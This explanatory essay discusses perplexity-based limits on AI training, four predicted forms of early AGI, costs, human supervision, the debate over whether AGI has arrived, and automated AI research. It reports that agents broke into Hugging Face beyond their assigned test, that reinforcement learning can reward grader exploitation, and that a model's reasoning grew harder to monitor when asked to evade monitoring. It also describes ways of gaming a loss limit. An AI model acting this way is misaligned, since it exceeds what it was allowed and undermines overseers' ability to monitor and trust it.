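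Limits on a model's loss account for gains in training efficiency, which limits on computing power miss. A developer who found a way to train twice as efficiently could make a stronger model without exceeding a compute limit, but the model's loss would be lower. A METR staff member whom Mowshowitz quotes thinks perplexity, which is calculated from loss, would be a much better basis for limits, because much of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, calls perplexity a natural metric for setting limits and hopes other companies will publish theirs.

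Mint's *Explained* reports that Pachocki conceded that "Perplexity does not directly correspond to a task we care about". This matters more when developers use perplexity to set a limit than when they use it as a research tool, because nobody knows which abilities will appear at which loss. Developers might stop well short of anything dangerous or find they had set the limit too low.

A limit would also push companies towards whatever it doesn't restrict, most obviously post-training and longer reasoning, which can make a model more capable without lowering its base model's loss. Ivanov concludes from his study of open-weight models that a limit could at most halve the rate of progress, if his result applies to the leading companies. At 52% of the normal rate, a year's worth of progress would take a little under two years. Ivanov adds that this slowdown might still be worth having, or even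 be the right amount.

"At most" seems too strong, though. If Pachocki is right that post-training mainly draws out abilities that pretraining created, the gains from post-training could run out while the limit was in force, and progress would slow by more than half. But companies would also move money and researchers from pretraining to post-training, which might speed up those gains. Ivanov's data come from a period when companies were free to improve both, so we can't tell from them which effect would be larger.

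The limit is meant to give monitoring time to catch up, but it could lead to more reinforcement learning, which might also make models harder to monitor. A company that could no longer improve its base model would have a stronger reason to rely on this trial-and-error training, which can reward a model for exploiting its grader.

Companies could also raise a model's measured loss without making the model less useful. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that assigns zero probability to every token containing the letter Z. Its loss on ordinary text is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. A subtler trick would be to multiply every probability by 0.9 and assign the remaining tenth to a token that never occurs. This raises the loss by −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, so a model at 0.70 would appear to be at about 0.81. The company could remove the useless token before using the model and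 lose nothing. An inspector with access to the model would easily catch this trick, but one who received only the reported loss probably would not.

Differences in how companies split text into tokens create a similar opportunity. Davidmanheim objects that these differences would make Anthropic's models look closer to any limit than OpenAI's, and a company could make its models look further from the limit by switching to longer tokens. Inspectors could solve this by measuring loss per character instead of per token.

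On the other hand, a limit on loss would give companies a reason to keep the test text out of their training data, because a leak would make a model appear closer to the limit than it was. Companies that want a high benchmark score have the opposite incentive, since they benefit if the questions leak.

A limit on perplexity could also favour some development paths over others. LeCun's JEPA models predict abstract descriptions and don't assign a probability to each token, so they have no comparable loss. A system that learned entirely from its own experience, as Silver hopes to build, might not be a language model. A limit that applied only to language models would make these alternatives more attractive to companies and investors, whether or not they were safer or easier to monitor. Pachocki's "other measurements" would have to cover these systems, but he hasn't specified what the measurements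 would be.

He also didn't set a first limit or a date. According to the Reuters report cited in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), the proposal doesn't specify the safety milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. Companies would need to agree on the milestone before pausing at a limit. Otherwise, the company most eager to continue could argue for a test that its own monitoring already passes.

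## What the first AGI systems would look like

A common limit on perplexity would apply to the first AGI only if it were a language model. People who favour different development paths expect different kinds of system, and some of these would arrive with much more warning than others.

### Four predicted forms

The prediction closest to what AI companies now sell is a language model that works as a remote employee. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described one in his essay series "Situational Awareness" (2024). A company would onboard the system like a new hire, give it accounts on its software and assign it whole projects. Aschenbrenner thought developers would build such a system by scaling models further and "unhobbling" them, for example by giving them long-term memory and the use of a computer.

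He expected the models' abilities to grow steadily but thought their economic effect might jump. A limited model is useful only after somebody has built a product around it, which takes months, and a better model may arrive before the product is ready. A system that could work out for itself how a company operates wouldn't need a product built around it, so many employers could adopt it at about the same time.

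Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in 2019 that AGI need not be a single system. Developers automate their own research one task at a time, such as collecting data or testing a trained network. Eventually they could offer an AI service for nearly every task, including building new services. If a hospital needed a program to read an unusual kind of scan, a development service would gather examples, train the program and check it. The whole collection, which Drexler called "Comprehensive AI Services", could take on any new job even though no part of it would have broad abilities or long-term goals.

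Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied a similar idea to language-model agents in "Distributional AGI Safety" (2025). In their example, a financial analysis is too much for any single agent, so one agent hands out the work while others find company filings, extract the figures and analyse the trend. They call a general system of this kind a "patchwork AGI", and they expect it partly because a cheap specialised agent is often good enough. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika argue from biology in "Artificial symbiotic intelligence" (2026). They expect the next major transition in the history of life to be social because earlier ones, from multicellular organisms to human culture, were highly social.

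General models have kept taking over tasks that used to need separate systems, such as translation and image recognition. This is some evidence against the first AGI systems being made of specialised parts. But a group of models can do more than any one of them alone, even if they are all copies of the same model, because they can work in parallel and check each other's work.

Sutskever's fast learner, like system B from the earlier thought experiment, would not know how to do any job when it was first released. He told Patel that its release would involve trial and error, with copies learning different occupations by doing them. He expected such a system in 5 to 20 years, assuming that somebody first finds a better learning method.

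Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, expects something more abrupt. His argument in "Foom & Doom" (2025) is roughly this:

1. Human intelligence comes largely from a fairly simple learning algorithm in the cortex, the brain's outer layer.
2. Language models get most of their ability by imitating people, so scaling them won't produce the same thing.
3. The brain needs little data and energy, so a computer running its algorithm would need little computing power.
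4. Until researchers understand the algorithm well, their prototypes will do worse than language models and attract little notice.
5. So a small team could go from apparently irrelevant results to superhuman AI very quickly.

Byrnes guesses that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence might take zero to thirty person-years of research. Even at the upper end, ten people could finish in three years.

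Having the right algorithm may not be enough. A newborn child presumably has it and still needs many years to become a useful engineer. A program that learned a hundred times as fast could do fifteen years of learning in about eight weeks, but only if it could learn from text and simulations without waiting on physical events. The history of neural networks also suggests a longer delay. Researchers had the basic method for training them in the 1980s, but networks won the ImageNet contest only in 2012, with far more data and computing power. Byrnes has to assume that a brain-like algorithm would need much less of both.

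| Predicted form | Path it assumes | First visible sign | How sudden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote employee (Aschenbrenner) | Scaling language models and adding memory and tools | Companies hand over projects that last weeks | Gradual in ability, perhaps a jump in use |
| Many services or agents (Drexler, Tomašev) | Ordinary progress on many narrower systems and on how they cooperate | A group finishes work that none of its members can do | Gradual, unless one missing skill was holding up many tasks |
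| Fast learner (Sutskever) | A new learning method, which developers then scale | A system with no professional skills learns a job as fast as a trainee | Sudden for researchers, slower for the economy |
| Compact brain-like algorithm (Byrnes) | Working out how the cortex learns | Modest results from a team few people have heard of | Very sudden |

### What the systems of 2026 resemble

The leading systems of late 2026 look most like the remote employee. The launch announcement for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a model that fills in forms, updates customer records and tests software through the same screens people use. In OpenAI's coding product, it can ask a question and keep working on whatever doesn't depend on the answer. It can also keep notes when its working memory fills up, and search earlier parts of the session for anything it didn't note. But this memory is text, so it has the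 weakness Patel illustrated with his saxophone students.

The newest systems also contain groups of agents. The software developer Theo Browne, in a review that Willison quotes, found that GPT-6.2 Astra could bring in many subagents and manage them pretty well. However, two hours after he asked it to make a new level for a computer game, it was stuck. It had asked him which of two obscurely named video files one of its own reviewing agents was writing to, instead of asking that agent, as a human manager would have done.

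A much larger group attracted attention in July, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. *Google DeepMindが描く「AGIの次」 超知能に至る4つの経路と6つのボトルネック* (一色, 2026) reports that Hugging Face recorded some 17,600 operations over four and a half days and concluded that the techniques were ordinary and only the scale was unusual. This supports the idea that many agents of ordinary skill can do something remarkable together. It fits Drexler's version less well, because he imagined specialised services that do what customers order, and these were general models doing something nobody had asked for.

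There is little evidence for the other two forms. Astra learned ARC Prize's small games quickly, but nobody has shown a system that learns a whole occupation the way a trainee does. Byrnes's theory predicts that no such evidence would exist yet, so its absence hardly counts against him. His argument has the same drawback as Goertzel and Wigmore's defence of half-built systems, since a project that was making no progress would look the same. Byrnes's second premise, that AGI has to wait for a different algorithm, is more vulnerable because it becomes harder to defend if language models keep producing original research.

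### Why an uneven profile is likely

The first AGI systems would probably have uneven, or "jagged", abilities, as today's models do. An AI system that learns from different data, on different hardware and for different purposes than a person is unlikely to have the same strengths. Language models read far more than anyone could, they get much more practice at tasks a program can check, and developers can copy them perfectly. But they have never had to navigate a physical place or maintain a friendship. Of the four forms, the brain-like algorithm seems most likely to have a humanlike mix of abilities, though it too might begin without the drives and senses that guide a child's learning.

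OpenAI's own results show how unevenly one new model can improve on the last.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Reading printed scores of string quartets (out of 1) | 0.19 | 0.84 |
| Scientific work at a command line (Terminal-Bench Science) | 22.4% | 64.6% |
| Professional tasks in AutomationBench | 18.1% | 41.4% |
| Medicinal chemistry (MedChemBench) | 47.4% | 49.3% |
| Life sciences (LifeSciBench) | 59.9% | 60.3% |

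Astra went from poor to good at reading sheet music, while its life-science score hardly changed despite plenty of room for improvement. These percentages don't show which abilities are above human level, because OpenAI gives no human scores for these tests, and 41% on a very hard test could be better than most professionals would score. They suggest that gaps in ability close at very different times, and that outsiders would have trouble guessing which one will close next.

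When a system's abilities are uneven, the date it qualifies as AGI depends heavily on how many abilities the definition allows to fall short. For example, if AGI requires ten abilities, a system's levels in them might vary around its own average with a standard deviation of 2, where one unit is the standard deviation among people. The lowest of the ten would typically be about 1.54 × 2, or 3.1 units, below the average. When that ability reached the human median, the system's average would be at about the 99.9th percentile of people. If only eight of the ten had to reach the median, the system would qualify when its average was at about the 90th percentile.

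The numbers are invented, but the effect would occur with any system whose abilities are uneven. Under a strict definition, the first AGI would already be superhuman at most things, and people would have lived for some time with systems that fell short in only one or two ways. Under a looser definition, AGI would come earlier and have obvious faults.

### Whether a system with gaps can be general

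People count as generally intelligent even though nobody can do everything, so "general" can't mean having no gaps. A brilliant physicist, for example, may be unable to recognise faces or read music.

But some gaps matter much more than others. Being unable to read music affects only musical work, while failing to notice one's own mistakes, or to remember what a colleague explained last week, affects nearly every job. People can also usually fix a gap or work around it, as the physicist could by taking music lessons or learning to recognise colleagues by their voices. A system with frozen parameters can sometimes work around a gap too, for example by writing a program to do arithmetic it would otherwise get wrong, but a lasting fix may have to wait for the next version.

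A sensible use of "general" would therefore allow gaps in particular skills but not in the abilities a system needs to learn and correct itself. By that standard, Sutskever's learner would be general on its first day, while a remote employee that could do a thousand jobs but retained no corrections might not be. Even small gaps in skills can affect most projects. If a system can't do 5% of tasks and a project consists of twenty different tasks, it can complete only about 36% of projects (0.95^20) without help from a person.

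### What early systems would cost

An early AGI that worked like a remote employee would probably cost more to run than its successors, but not a prohibitive amount. OpenAI charges $10 per million tokens that Astra reads and $50 per million that it writes. An agent that wrote 50 tokens a second for eight hours would produce 1.44 million tokens, costing $72. Reading could cost more. If the agent took 500 actions in a day and reread 100,000 tokens of earlier work before each, it would read 50 million tokens, which would cost $500 at full price. OpenAI has separate rates for text that the model has already processed, so the actual bill could be much lower.

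In OpenAI's simulations, Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of ordinary computer work, and took roughly 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took 75 minutes. OpenAI also lets customers pay twice as much per token for up to twice the speed.

The price of a given ability has been falling quickly. *Что будет после AGI* (2026) reports an estimate by Tim Genewein of Google DeepMind that a task needing $1 billion of computing today might need only $1,000 in ten years if trends continue. That is a fourfold drop each year, which would cut the $340 that Astra's best run cost per ARC-AGI-3 game to about $21 in two years, close to the $18 that a successful human tester earned per game.

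In June, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) used a similar trend in a thought experiment. As 一色 summarises it, if developers could run only 1,000 copies of the first AGI and the model never improved, they could run 100 million five years later. This assumes that effective computing power grows tenfold a year, with hardware getting 1.5 times better, algorithms getting 3 times better and spending growing 2.5 times each year. The spending assumption should be treated with caution, because it implies almost hundredfold growth in five years. With constant spending, the same trend gives about 1.8 million copies, still a very large workforce.

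Byrnes has suggested that a single gaming graphics chip might be enough to run a brain-like AGI. If so, its developers could make thousands of copies as soon as they had one that worked, and there would be no period when a high price limited its effects.

### How much supervision they would need

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in "Research acceleration" that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to step in.

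That doesn't have to be a lot of help. If agents get stuck at random and half of all six-hour tasks need help, each agent gets stuck about once in nine hours. Suppose each interruption takes a person fifteen minutes and checking each finished task takes thirty. One person could then look after about nine agents. If checking takes three hours, which is quite possible for a research result, the number drops to two. These estimates are optimistic, because the true share was above half and excludes failed tasks, which presumably took up people's time too.

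How quickly people can check results may therefore limit early systems more than how often the systems get stuck. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, makes a similar prediction for science, where the biggest question is how to validate the coming wave of AI-generated ideas. Agents could do some of this checking for one another, but copies of the same model may overlook the same mistakes.

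OpenAI also supervises Astra for safety, using automatic monitors that can stop it when its reasoning or actions look unauthorised. The company acknowledges that these checks sometimes interrupt legitimate work. It also found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's in tests that explicitly asked the model to evade monitoring. So better models won't necessarily need less supervision. They may make fewer mistakes but be harder to check, and a mistake by an agent with wide access to a company's systems would do more damage.

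### Whether there would be a clear moment

In *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, a 2023 conversation with Patel, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg proposed testing a system on a wide range of things people can typically do. If it matched people on all of them, and testers who tried still couldn't find a cognitive task on which it fell short, he would call it AGI for all practical purposes. This is much like the rule Chollet announced a year later.

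Such a test can't produce an exact date. The evidence from failing to find a counterexample is weak after a day and strong after a year, so people would agree only gradually and after the fact, when the system was already out of date.

Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, prefers to measure "transformative AI" with what he calls the Economic Turing Test. As Fletcher and Khan explain it, an agent passes if it does a job so well that the employer decides to hire it without knowing it is an AI. Transformative AI has arrived once AI can pass the test for half of all jobs, weighted by pay. In principle, this would give a date for its arrival, but nobody is likely to run thousands of secret job trials. A system could also pass each trial after separate training for each job.

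Contracts can also create an official date for the arrival of AGI, for reasons that have little to do with the technology. Fletcher and Khan describe an arrangement between Microsoft and OpenAI that required independent experts to verify any declaration of AGI. They point out that such a threshold changes incentives even when the systems stay the same, because a company may gain from postponing the declaration or being vague about its model's abilities.

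Some people who follow the field closely expect no single moment when AGI arrives. Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, written in August 2025, compares AI progress with the films at a yearly computer-graphics conference. Each year's images looked astonishingly real until the next year's showed what was missing, such as natural hair. Its author was sure that the AI of the time was not AGI but found it increasingly hard to explain why. According to 一色, Genewein and colleagues also doubt that society will experience AGI as a single step. They expect a succession of changes in different fields, though they don't rule out a rapid transition if AI systems start improving themselves.

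Gradual and sudden forms of AGI would need to be tracked differently. Someone watching for a remote employee can follow benchmark scores and company accounts. Neither would help detect Byrnes's small team, whose early results would look worse than a chatbot's. To detect the fast learner, testers would have to run long trials with new jobs, which hardly anyone does now.

### The dispute over whether AGI is already here

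In February 2026 Nature published an essay by Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California San Diego, who argued that current language models already have human-level general intelligence. They think people define the term too strictly, because a generally intelligent system doesn't have to be perfect, know everything, think like a person or outperform everyone. People judge each other's intelligence by behaviour, and by that standard, they argued, the models' abilities were broad and deep enough. Among other evidence, they cited a version of the Turing test that GPT-4.5 had passed, in which judges took it for the human 73% of the time.

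In their Nature reply, "Statistical approximation is not general intelligence", Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus object to inferring general intelligence from behaviour. They argue that a system trained on an enormous record of human responses can respond as people do in familiar situations without having the ability that lets people cope with unfamiliar ones. Chen's side can fairly ask what behaviour would convince them, since nobody can directly inspect another person's general intelligence either. The obvious answer is good performance on truly new tasks, and the evidence on that has shifted since February, because Astra did well on unfamiliar games.

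In September, OpenAI claimed that the AGI era had begun. Its launch announcement for Astra made the less controversial claim that Astra was "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". According to Expansión, Marcus disputed that Astra was AGI. Google DeepMind's position that month was that AGI was close (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*). Fletcher and Khan cite Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, for the view that some models have already reached a kind of AGI, because Claude writes code about as well as the company's best engineers. Coding is only one ability, so this is much stronger evidence of coding skill than of generality.

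Much of this disagreement would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. Chen and colleagues compare models with ordinary individuals and tolerate gaps. By their standard, Astra is presumably AGI, and so were several models before it. Legg's test is stricter, and it seems too early to say that Astra passes. A slightly newer version gets stuck on a question about its own files, and the best model completed only 12% of GDPx's long professional tasks. But an ordinary person would fail many of those tasks too, so failing them shows less than failing something most people can do. The learning criterion requires a system that keeps what it learns, and evidence of one is still missing.

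People in the industry also have reasons to prefer one answer. A company raising money benefits from the claim that AGI has arrived, and a critic who has said for years that language models can't lead to AGI benefits from the claim that it hasn't.

### What AI systems contribute to AI research

AI research is a useful test of whether AI can do a remote employee's work because it includes both routine engineering and open-ended judgement. Automating it could also affect how AI develops next. The companies' own figures suggest that AI's share of this work is growing rapidly. Anthropic said in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February.

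Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, as it acknowledges, and people still supervise the work that Claude leads. The share of work that Claude leads also doesn't measure how much faster research goes. If Claude did its 26% instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, about 1.35 times as much research would get done in the same time. Still, measurement problems alone can't easily explain the growth within six months, provided that Anthropic rated both months in the same way.

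OpenAI has rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, according to *2027*, a personal blog by The Random Archivist. OpenAI's safety framework reserves that rating for models that help its researchers about as much as a good mid-career research engineer would. The blog also quotes Google co-founder Sergey Brin as saying in October that Google was "starting to get onto that RSI [recursive self-improvement] treadmill".

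An independent study, "Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?" (2026), found a clearer limit. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors judged the results and rejected both. A further run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol turned out much the same.

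Two cases can't establish a general success rate, both models are older than Astra, and researchers who have answered a question themselves may judge the models' answers harshly. But the result agrees with OpenAI's description of its intern, which works on well-defined tasks while "people still set our research priorities". In 2026 AI systems could carry out a great deal of research, but there was much less evidence that they could decide what was worth doing or recognise when an answer was good enough.

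### Whether scaled models could find their successor

The four predictions need not compete, since one kind of system could help to produce another. Adam Marblestone put the idea to Transformer by saying that nobody has to claim scaling will solve continual learning automatically. A scaled model "might invent a way to solve continual learning, because it's a researcher". The argument needs these premises:

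1. Developers can turn language models into good AI researchers without first making them learn as efficiently as people.
2. A much better learning method exists, and such researchers could find it.
3. They would have the computing power to try their ideas and a reliable way to recognise the right one.
4. So scaling could lead to AGI even if the AGI is not a scaled language model.

Marblestone himself doubts this will happen soon, because he thinks language models will struggle to go outside the current paradigm. Patel is more dismissive. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he finds it very implausible that an automated researcher without a child's basic ability to learn could solve a problem that people have failed to solve for most of a century. He compares the plan to the old joke about a business that loses money on every sale and hopes to make it up in volume.

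His objection is less decisive than it sounds, because an inventor doesn't need the ability that the invention provides. People built aircraft without being able to fly, and evolution learns extremely slowly, yet it produced brains that learn fast. Evolution shows that a poor learner can find a good learning method, but it took hundreds of millions of years and an enormous number of trials, so it gives no reason to expect the same result within a few years.

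Patel also doubts that companies would pay to teach models office software if they expected to automate AI research soon. But they may want revenue in the meantime.

Pachocki is more hopeful about automated research because of how suddenly OpenAI's models began to answer open mathematical questions. According to Free Press Journal, he thinks deep learning could advance as suddenly, because simple ideas in the field have often gone unnoticed for years. Residual connections, for example, add each layer's input to its output. They take one line of code, and in 2015 they made it practical to train networks with more than a hundred layers. If many such ideas remain, a system that could test ideas continuously might find several in quick succession.

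AI's input into the design of OpenAI's latest models may be an early sign of this. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, likewise expects much faster gains within a year or two as AI begins to automate AI research the way it has mathematics. Paul Christiano helped invent the method of training models on human feedback and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, but gave these lectures in a personal capacity.

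The comparison with mathematics is imperfect because ideas for training models are harder to check than formal proofs. A program can check a proof in minutes, and a correct proof stays correct, but a training idea has to be tested by experiment, and OpenAI has found that changes that work in small models can fail in large ones. If one in a hundred promising ideas works at full size and each full-size trial costs $1 million, a success costs about $100 million, however many ideas the automated researchers suggest. They would lower that cost only if they were also better at predicting which ideas would work.

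Google DeepMind's November essay, *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), covers the period after AGI, but two of its four routes to superintelligence, a shift to a new technical paradigm and recursive self-improvement, bear on this argument. According to *Что будет после AGI*, Genewein sees continual learning, world models and the invention of truly new concepts among the weaknesses of current models, and reports no consensus on whether improving existing architectures would be enough to fix them. The June paper treats the routes as parallel, with effects that could multiply. Automated research that finds a new paradigm would be one example.

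That paper also contains the strongest reason to doubt premise 2. Alexander Lerchner, one of its authors, suggests that models may face a barrier to forming new abstractions. He argues that a model trained only on science from before Newton could hardly arrive at general relativity, because it would lack concepts such as calculus and electromagnetism. People also lacked those concepts and eventually invented them, so the example doesn't prove that a machine couldn't. But it shows that the argument depends on what human-like learning requires. Today's models may be able to find it if it needs only a clever combination of known techniques, but they have rarely, if ever, been shown to invent a concept that nobody has yet.

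Lerchner's barrier would slow some sciences more than others. New concepts need testing against the world, and chemists have to wait for reactions to run. Experiments on learning algorithms run on computers, so the barrier should delay automated AI research less than automated chemistry.

Premise 3 raises the problem of measurement again. Mediafax's *De la inteligența artificială generală la „superinteligență”* reports Genewein's warning that self-improvement can stall when evaluation methods are unreliable. Automated researchers will tend to find whatever their tests reward. If developers tell them to lower a model's loss, they should find better ways to pretrain, but the model could remain just as unable to remember a correction. To find a continual learner, they would need tests that last for weeks or months. Running more agents in parallel would not shorten those tests, although shorter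 trials might predict the results.

The best early evidence for the whole argument would be an AI system proposing a method that lets a model learn an unfamiliar job from far fewer examples or retain what it learned for far longer. Pachocki hasn't disclosed whether any of the design input to OpenAI's latest models included such a method.
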